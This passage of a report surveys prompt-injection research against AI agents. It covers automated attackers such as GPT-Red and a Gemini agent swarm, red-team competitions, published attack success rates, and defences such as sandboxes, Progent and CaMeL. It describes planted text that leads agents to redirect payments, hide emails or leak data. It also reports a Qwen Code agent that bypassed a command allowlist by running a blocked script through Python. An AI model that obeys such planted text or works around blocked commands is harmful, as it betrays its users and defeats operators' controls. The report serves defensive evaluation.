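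Hofer and colleagues compared the first two methods on AgentDojo. With attacks designed to work across many tasks, language-model search succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and gradient search succeeded 24.1% of the time. Replacing tokens at random did about as well as following the gradient, so access to the model's weights gave the attacker little advantage.

Gradient attacks did even worse on stronger models. An attacker can't run gradient search directly on a model whose weights are secret, so the researchers built attacks on Qwen3-4B and tested them on other models. Larger Qwen models followed 22–36% of the attacks, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed less than 2%. Kurakin and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that gradient attacks are less effective on larger and newer models. The drop between model families suggests that differences in design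 and training matter as well as size.

Language-model search also rarely worked against GPT-5, with a success rate of about 5% per run. But over four searches, the reusable attacks succeeded at least once in 30% of the scenarios. Success also depended heavily on the attacker model. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of the weaker GPT-5 Mini to write reusable attacks on Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. If that pattern holds, attacks will improve as models improve, even without new methods.

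### Using an attacker model to train the defender

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections and then used to harden GPT-5.6 against them. Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the same stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model.

The method trains attacker and defender models against each other. In each round, the attacker gets a goal, such as making an agent run an untrusted program, and a place to put its text, such as one search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the final version works within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defender improves, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often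 settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than human testers had. After practising in a simulation, it also got the AI agent running a live vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

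One attack that GPT-Red found uses text that imitates the target's private reasoning, a weakness that Ye and colleagues had found independently. In chat tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The improvement carried over less completely to groups of attacks that OpenAI had held out of training, including all those in agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these groups. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.

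These are OpenAI's figures for its own model, and GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks, so the figures are weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker that works differently. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by people, but that test was static because the attacks were fixed texts from an earlier competition. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved".

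### What has changed since 2025

The success rates in *The Attacker Moves Second* are out of date because developers have since replaced the tested models with more resistant ones. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks written by people in the same public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Many of the simpler automated attacks no longer work on leading models either.

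The central finding of 2025 has held up better, since new attackers still succeed where old ones fail. Kurakin and colleagues built a swarm of agents that work in teams, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. With Google's protections outside the model switched off, the swarm could get Gemini models to follow planted text, including models that had looked robust on public tests. Every target was less resistant to more capable attacker models. An attack success rate that is low today may therefore rise as attackers improve, even if the agent stays the same.

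## How often do planted instructions work against current agents?

Success rates published in 2026 for planted instructions range from zero to 99%, depending on the agent, the attacker and how successes are counted. In the swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against the strongest target and in 99 against each of the weakest.

### Google DeepMind's swarm test

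The researchers used Gemini to generate 249 simulated tools in 53 fields, such as banking, recipes and home lighting, and built 100 scenarios from them. As in the tutoring example, each scenario has text in the last tool result that is meant to trigger a single call to an unrelated tool. The attack succeeds only if the model makes that call in its next turn with essentially every detail right, so near misses count as resistance.

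The swarm had eight teams of two agents. Each agent could make 20 tries per scenario, for a total of 320. After every try, the agent received a graded score showing how close the target had come to making the call. The agents started with a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model.

Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most resistant target. With Argon attacking and Google's protections outside the model switched off, the targets resisted in these shares of scenarios:

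| Target | Resisted the first 150 tries | Resisted all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

The swarm was still breaking new scenarios against Argon when it ran out of tries. It broke 13 in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the next 170. With more tries, it would probably have broken more, so the 66% depends on where the researchers stopped.

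When the weaker Gemini Flash or open-weight models ran the swarm, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 97% to 100% of scenarios. So for now, an attacker needs a model about as capable as Argon to break it within 150 attempts.

An attacker that learns from one target to the next can also succeed more often than the table suggests. In a separate test, the swarm began with no strategies but could save each successful one for later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the first 150 tries in only 5% of scenarios, compared with 34% when the swarm had a fixed list of strategies. Kurakin and colleagues ran this comparison only on 3.8 Flash, so Argon's resistance to an attacker that learns this way is unknown.

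### What the harmless goals measure

In 34% of scenarios, the swarm could get Argon to act on text that had no authority over it. The attacker's goals were harmless, so this figure is not a rate of theft or damage.

Kurakin and colleagues point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously. However, each scenario required only one call, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could lead Argon through a whole sequence.

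The researchers also ran a smaller test with harmful goals and Google's external protections switched on. The GLM-5.3 version of the swarm attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six within 25 tries. In the main study, the same attacker had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 tries. The goals, number of tries and protections all differed between the tests, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

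### A competition between people and 13 models

Human attackers provide a check on these automated results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of the attack out of its final message to the user. In one scenario, contestants had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

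The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks much less secure when successes are counted by scenario. Contestants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that contestants were running out of them. In the researchers' sample, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

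The contest favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. A stronger attacker than those who took part, such as the Google swarm, could exceed that bound.

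The models in that competition are now old, and newer ones resist its attacks much better. Gray Swan and its partners built a more current benchmark from 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a single try succeeded 0.2% of the time against that model and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one of 15 tries succeeded 2.0% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. The attacks were reused, and nobody revised them to beat the models in the comparison.

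### Zero successes in 720 runs

The lowest published rate comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available in July 2026. An attempt succeeded if the agent took an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. In auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, all 720 attempts failed against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. With Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

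The test shows little about what auto mode adds, because attacks on the Claude models rarely succeeded without it. With auto mode off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 runs if that average covers the same three models. Auto-review had more room to lower the success rate, which was 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models it tested or to their reviewers. The result is therefore better evidence about reused attacks than about a determined attacker who can practise on the current product. The choice of Opus 4.7 could also have affected the comparison between companies in either direction. Attacks developed on one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, or Anthropic might already have trained its newer models to resist attacks that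 exploit the old one's weaknesses.

Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes doesn't mean a zero rate. Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of success and all the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest value of *p* that still gives this result at least a 5% chance serves as a 95% upper limit:

- With 720 independent runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or about 0.4%.
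- With 72 independent scenarios, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4%.

The second calculation applies if all ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, so that repeating them adds no information. Its limit is on the share of scenarios an attacker could break. The actual limit is probably between the two, because Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed when they replayed it on the same model, which means repeated runs add some information. Neither limit applies to a different set of attacks.

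The same caution applies to the result for Codex, because each scenario ran ten times and the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios. The gap between the two products is therefore less certain than 720 runs of each would suggest.

### What repeated tries add

If every try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This formula can misstate the risk if the tries aren't independent.

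This formula overestimates the attacker's success in a published example. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical desktop without safeguards. From that rate, the formula predicts that an attacker would succeed in 98% of scenarios within 20 tries and in practically all of them within 200. The reported figure at 200 tries was 78.6%.

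Some scenarios were much harder to break than others, so the tries were not independent and did not have equal chances of success. The 78.6% figure matches 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later desktop tests use 14 scenarios. If the Opus 4.6 test also used 14, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios and failed on all 200 tries in the other three.

Anthropic's published counts for Opus 4.8 show the same pattern. On a desktop, 200 of 2,800 attempts (7.14%) succeeded, all of them in seven of the 14 scenarios. In each of the other seven, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had had a 7.14% chance of success, the probability of all 200 failing in any one scenario would have been less than one in two million.

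GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the Gray Swan benchmark are a milder case. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on one try. If tries were independent, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 tries, almost twice the reported 20.0%.

A low attack success rate per attempt can describe an agent that is slightly vulnerable in every task, where a persistent attacker will eventually succeed, or one that is secure in most tasks but easy to hijack in a few. In the second case, the right response is to find those tasks and restrict what the agent can do in them, which requires results for each scenario as well as an average.

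### Coding, desktop and browser use

The success rate also depends on the type of work. Anthropic tested four of its models as coding agents, as desktop agents that look at the screen and click, and as browser agents. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models reasoned before acting.

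| Model | Coding, 200 tries per scenario | Desktop, 200 tries per scenario | Browser, 10 tries per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

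The table is better for comparing models within a column than for ranking types of work. For Opus 5, the attack success rate is highest in browser use when measured by attempt, but highest in coding when measured by scenario. Attackers had 20 times as many tries per scenario in coding as in browser use. An automated attacker also wrote the coding and desktop attacks, while professional human testers wrote the browser ones.

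Those comparisons show that resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. Mythos 5 was one of the models most resistant to hijacking in coding, but in a browser it was almost as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8. The effect of reasoning before acting also varied by setting. Without it, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 rose to 17.44% in coding but fell to 17.8% in a browser.

The desktop result for Opus 5 rests on very little data, since all the successful attacks came from one of 14 scenarios. If those 14 were a random sample of desktop tasks, the true share of vulnerable tasks could be anywhere from under 1% to about a third. In the coding tests, the automated attacker practised on earlier models and then reused what it had learned on the latest ones. This may have favoured the newer model and account for some of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

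Safeguards outside the model made the clearest difference in browser tasks. With auto mode on, attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5, compared with 71 without it, and only one against Opus 4.8, compared with 81. This is much stronger evidence that auto mode adds protection than the Trajectory Labs test, because attacks on these models often succeeded without it. In coding and desktop tasks, Anthropic added only a check that scans tool results for planted instructions, which helped less. Against Opus 4.8 on a desktop, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from seven to eight.

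These are Anthropic's figures for its own models, and it has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Other developers also report progress. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of less than 1% for recent Gemini models covers only reused attacks from the Gray Swan competition, and the swarm's new attacks still succeeded against Argon.

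### Why the published rates disagree

Even when two tests cover the same model and count single attempts, they can give very different answers. Anthropic published all of these figures:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one try | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Trajectory Labs, no automated reviewer | 0.09% (average of recent Claude models) | 19.03% |
| Trajectory Labs, automated reviewer on | 0% | 5.83% |

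Planted instructions worked against GPT-5.6 Sol six times as often in the Trajectory Labs test without a reviewer as in the benchmark, but they still worked very rarely against Claude. The tests differ in more than difficulty. The Trajectory Labs scenarios included many browser tasks, and Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models did worse on those. The testers also connected both agents to the browser through their own software, which lacked the protections in each company's browser extension, so the risk might be different for someone using the official extension.

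Tests by the same company can also change. VentureBeat reports that every attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, even without safeguards. A few months later, Anthropic reported a 7.03% attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, but a better attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the rise. Comparing models requires running the same attacks on each, and the comparison is still unfair if the attacker practised on only one of them.

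Reported success rates depend on both how a study defines success and which attacks it uses. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of about 92% against both desktop and browser agents, averaged over 10 defence set-ups for desktop agents and 11 for browser agents. The attacks were pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in, prove the user was human or allow notifications. Their visible text contained no obviously malicious instruction, and the harmful destination appeared only in the page's code. A language model rewrote the pop-ups over up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

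An attack succeeded if the agent requested a file, typed something into a fake login page or granted a permission, depending on the scenario. Zhang and colleagues tested published research defences rather than the full set of protections in a commercial product, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's result of zero. But it does show that a low injection rate may not cover every type of attack. An agent can reliably ignore commands hidden in a web page and still fall for a convincing fake login page, much as a person would.

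## Do defences outside the model hold up better?

Defences outside the model are built on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool it, and they limit what it can do afterwards. For example, an agent that falls for a fake login page can only enter a password it has, on a site it can reach. In the tests so far, adaptive attacks have weakened these defences much less than they have weakened prompting and detectors. But strict limits also block legitimate work, and commercial products offer them unevenly.

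### Limiting what an agent can reach

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job needs. For an agent, this means limiting its tools, accounts and files to those the task requires. An agent that only summarises email, for example, needs no tool for sending it.

Coding agents are harder to limit this way because their main tool can run any command. A sandbox restricts what those commands can affect. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built a strict sandbox to test how well coding agents work under company security rules. The agent can read files anywhere but can write only to its working folders and a few others for settings and temporary files. It runs as an ordinary user and can't gain administrator rights. Its network traffic goes through a relay that blocks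 any address outside an allowlist of about 205 domains. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

Each limit covers only some kinds of harm. Making files read-only prevents tampering but not theft. A network allowlist prevents theft only if the attacker can't collect the data through an allowed site. An agent could, for example, publish stolen files on a code-hosting site that is allowed because developers need it.

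These limits work whatever the reason for the agent's mistake, so they also guard against accidents such as the deleted databases described earlier.

### Checking each tool call

Access rules that cover whole tools are often too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name must allow both or block both.

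A policy engine also checks the details of each call. In Progent, a research system from 2025, a language model writes rules for the task based on the user's request. For the rent task, a rule might allow changes to payment 7, the rent, but to no other payment. Ordinary code then checks every call the agent proposes and blocks any that break the rules. An operator can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it.

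The user's request rarely contains every detail the rules need. In the rent task, the payment's number appears only when the agent lists the standing payments. Progent therefore lets the model that writes the rules revise them as tool results arrive. This makes the rules more precise, but it also exposes that model to outside text, which an attacker can use to try to make it loosen the rules.

### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

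CaMeL, another 2025 design, avoids this problem by separating planning from reading. One model writes a complete program from the user's request and never receives outside text. A second model reads the outside text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the budget document to the address in Dana's latest email. An attacker has added a line to the document that tells any agent reading it to send the user's last ten messages to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

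1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program with four steps: find Dana's latest email, extract the address, fetch the budget document, and send the document to that address.
2. The software runs the first two steps. It gives the email to the reading model, which returns an address, and the software labels the address as coming from that email.
3. The software fetches the document and labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it. The planted line is now inside the system, but the planning model has already finished its work and never reads it.
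4. Before sending the document, the software checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy allows documents to go only to people who may already read them, and Dana is one of them, the document goes out.

No step in the program sends the ten messages, so the planted line has no effect.

The fixed plan wouldn't help if the attacker forged the email from Dana and put their own address in it. The plan sends the document to whatever address the email contains, so only the policy check could stop the theft. That check would fail if the policy accepted any address found in an email.

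FIDES, also from 2025, uses labels of this kind. One label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and another records who may see it. Anything the agent derives from the data keeps these labels. Before each sensitive action, a fixed check compares the labels with the policy and blocks the action if it would break the policy.

### What these designs guarantee

If the software works correctly and the policy is right, text planted in a document can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, however the attacker words it. No detector or trained model offers a comparable guarantee.

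Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems and identify several gaps. The systems depend on data being correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted from the start. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats it as trusted, and FIDES also trusts data with a missing label. The systems control actions, so they don't prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. CaMeL's developers also showed that data can leak indirectly. For example, an attacker may be able to make the program fail only when a secret has a certain value, and then learn the value from whether it failed.

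A more basic difficulty is that many useful tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. A user might say, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." In such cases, CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the problem of people tiring of approvals.

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill using a document that contains both the real account number and a planted request to pay an additional "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so rules about tools, the order of steps or the source document can't reliably distinguish the real payment from the planted one.

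### Results under adaptive attack

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences. Two add warnings or markers to the prompt, four filter incoming text, and four limit actions. The last four are Progent, CaMeL and two newer systems, DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT plans the sequence of tool calls in advance and has a model judge any departure from it. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, came from outside content rather than from the user.

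The table shows the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Attack success is the share of 389 test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and task completion was measured without attacks.

| Defence | Kind | Tasks completed | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
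| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Action limits | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Action limits | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Action limits | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Action limits | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

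Ma and colleagues highlight five defences that kept the static attack's success rate low on this agent, and report that all but Progent weakened under the adaptive attack. Action limits do better in their full results, where CaMeL and ROPE didn't weaken either. DRIFT did, but successful attacks rose only from about 10 to 25. Ma and colleagues suggest that adaptive attacks do better against DRIFT because a model makes some of DRIFT's decisions while the agent is running.

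The advantage of action limits is smaller on models that resist attacks better. On GPT-5.4-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 8.7% of the time with no defence, 2.8–5.1% with the filters, and 1.0–1.8% with action limits.

A determined attacker may well do better than these figures suggest, because the attack had only six rounds to improve. To save money, the researchers also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT using a different supporting model from the one in the final test. Some of the researchers had helped to develop ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, although PIGuard's poor result suggests they weren't protecting their own work.

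More open-ended tasks were much harder for some of these systems. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 46.7% to 6.7%, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 12.7% of the time. ROPE did far better, with 43.3% of tasks completed and 2.9% of attacks succeeding. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because someone would have had to write detailed policies for each group of tasks. AgentDyn's developers had tested CaMeL themselves, and no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks.

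### A closer test of Progent

Progent's developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, but they mostly tested it against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested it against an attack aimed at Progent itself. They ran banking, Slack and office tasks three times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. Their attack presented the harmful step as routine and already approved, to try to get the model to add it to the rules.

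The researchers measured the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded in each of three groups of tasks, then averaged the three results. Progent cut this average from 25.8% to 4.2% with the standard attack, and the average was 2.6% with the adaptive one. The adaptive attack may have done worse because its milder wording was less likely to persuade the agent. A low success rate could therefore be due to a weak attack as much as to a strong defence.

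The average also hides differences between the tasks. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without Progent, so the result depends on the other two groups:

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Progent's protection reduced the share of Slack tasks the agent completed with the standard attack present from 47.5% to 20.8%. It also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

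The test is encouraging but small. It used eight user tasks from each group, a weak model and one hand-written attack. The researchers didn't test automatically optimised attacks, or attacks that reach their goal using only actions the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this approach.

### How much unneeded access remains

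If an agent ignores a planted instruction, it never attempts the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would have allowed that call. To measure this directly, Sharma and colleagues generated thousands of tool calls for 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, some needed for the task and some not, and recorded which calls each defence would allow.

Their main measure gives more weight to more harmful calls. A reversible action on the user's own data, such as reading a calendar, has a weight of 1. A reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3, and an irreversible one that affects only the user has a weight of 9. Irreversible actions that affect other people or involve money have a weight of 27. The score is

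unneeded access left open = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total weight of all unneeded calls).

Suppose a task has three unneeded calls: two calendar reads and a money transfer. A defence that allows only the reads scores 2/29 (about 7%), while one that allows only the transfer scores 27/29 (about 93%).

The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would permit each call, and AC4A enforces a policy that a model writes once for each task.

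| Defence | Unneeded access left open | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 8.8% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 41.5% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 22.7% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 30.9% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% (smaller sample) | 92.4% → 89.0% |

The first four defences differ too little in unneeded access to rank them reliably, but they differ greatly in how many tasks agents can complete. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of unneeded access open, yet the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent, so a low completion rate is not a sign of strong protection.

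Progent did not lower the task completion rate when Sonnet 5 wrote the rules, and lowered it by 5.2 percentage points with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the loss in the Qwen test may therefore have come from a weak model writing poor rules.

Auto mode, the only commercial product in the comparison, refused very few legitimate calls but left about three times as much unneeded access open as the research systems. It did only slightly better on this measure than a simple list of permitted tool names, which left 35.5% open. Auto mode is designed to block destructive or unauthorised actions, and many unneeded calls are neither. The researchers also had to put each call in the agent's standing instructions to make the agent propose it, which differs from normal use.

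Open access does harm only if the agent tries to use it, but the defences would have allowed every call needed for some of AgentDojo's attacks: 16 of 609 for CaMeL, 34 of 609 for Progent, and 74 of 581 for auto mode. CaMeL's figure shows that even a design with a firm guarantee depends on how good its policies are. Sharma and colleagues also found that much tighter rules, written from the known solution to each task, left only 0.2% of unneeded access open and still allowed 91% of the calls that a typical task required. A real system doesn't have that solution and has to work out the rules from the user's request.

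### What coding products provide

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 coding-agent products for ten security features, including network isolation, command allowlists and limits on which files an agent can change. Of the 400 combinations of product and feature, they confirmed that the feature was present in 205, and in 109 of those it was off until the user enabled it. One of the ten features, auto-approve, skips confirmations and is safer when off. Excluding it, 83 of 175 protections (47%) were off by default. For closed-source products, there was too little public information to settle 53% of the combinations.

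None of the ten features writes rules for a particular task, as Progent does, or fixes a plan in advance, as CaMeL does. Most users of coding agents therefore rely on older, coarser limits.

The researchers tested those limits by running six products on 23 coding tasks, with attacks planted in places such as project files, tool descriptions and web services. They used one model, GLM-5.2, in all six products and compared the results with each protection on and off. Each task had several checks for completed work and several for successful attacks. The table shows the share of checks passed, averaged over the products where both settings were available.

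| Protection | Attack checks, off → on | Work checks, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
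| Marking a project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |

Products benefit from these limits, often with few drawbacks. By comparison, a filter for planted instructions reduced attack success only from 26.7% to 23.3% in the one product where the researchers could switch it on and off.

But protection varied widely between products. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, all 40 attack checks succeeded with limits on file locations turned off, and none succeeded with them on. In Claude Code, 39 of 40 succeeded either way, so a setting's name does not reliably indicate what it prevents.

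Agents could also achieve a forbidden result another way. In one run, Qwen Code's command allowlist blocked a malicious checking script. The agent then ran the same script through Python, which was on the allowlist. In another run, it finished the task without the script, so the workaround hadn't been necessary.

Zhu and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to get around each protection they tested. An attacker who knew about the list of blocked commands could look for a command that wasn't on it, so the low attack success rate measured with the list probably overstates how well it protects.

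### What strict limits cost

A limit disrupts an agent's legitimate work when it removes access that the work needs. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to install a software package that would secretly send data to the attacker during installation. Claude Code's network isolation stopped the theft by blocking the download, so the installation failed too. Across the six products, nearly all the work lost to network isolation involved network steps that the tasks required.

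Davidovich and colleagues measured how their strict sandbox affected 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 coding tasks. Every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its costs rose by 21%. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents working around what the sandbox blocked, such as by compiling a tool they couldn't download.

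Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the sandbox's rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Taking away administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 points, so the network and file limits contributed fairly little to the drop. The network allowlist included many sites that developers use, which may explain why it reduced performance much less than network isolation did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The researchers' own company, Accomplish AI, funded the study, which measured only how much the limits reduced performance, not how much security they added.

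The case against strict limits is that people will switch them off if they get in the way too often. When Zhu and colleagues let agents skip approval checks, a setting called auto-approve, the share of work checks passed rose from 77.1% to 95.4%, but the share of attack checks that succeeded rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. In Qwen Code, auto-approve nearly doubled the work completed, from 50.0% to 94.6%, so a user with a deadline would have a strong reason to turn it on. In Gemini CLI, it added only 2.3 percentage points of completed work, while attack success rose from 3.3% to 100%.

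None of these studies observed users choosing their settings, so it is unknown how often people disable limits because of their drawbacks. If this happens often, a moderate limit that users leave on could protect them better than a strict one.

Some researchers are trying to reduce the drawbacks of strict checks by using them only where they work well. SIEVE automatically approves calls that match the expected steps and data sources, and sends unclear cases to a model, which can approve the call, block it or ask the user. Liang and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time and the agent completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks.

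The system in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns each step with the commands in outside text weakened, and blocks a tool call if the agent no longer makes it in the rerun. They report that agents using it completed about 3% fewer tasks and used twice the usual number of tokens. In their tests, agents using CaMeL completed about 20% fewer tasks and used five times the usual number of tokens. CaMeL's developers reported smaller effects, with 77% of tasks completed instead of 84% and just under three times the tokens.

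These figures come from the systems' own developers, and both newer designs again let a model make part of the decision. He et al. found that an adaptive attacker could get past AttriGuard 6.6% of the time on an agent running Gemini 2.5. The newer designs have less overhead than CaMeL but offer a weaker guarantee.

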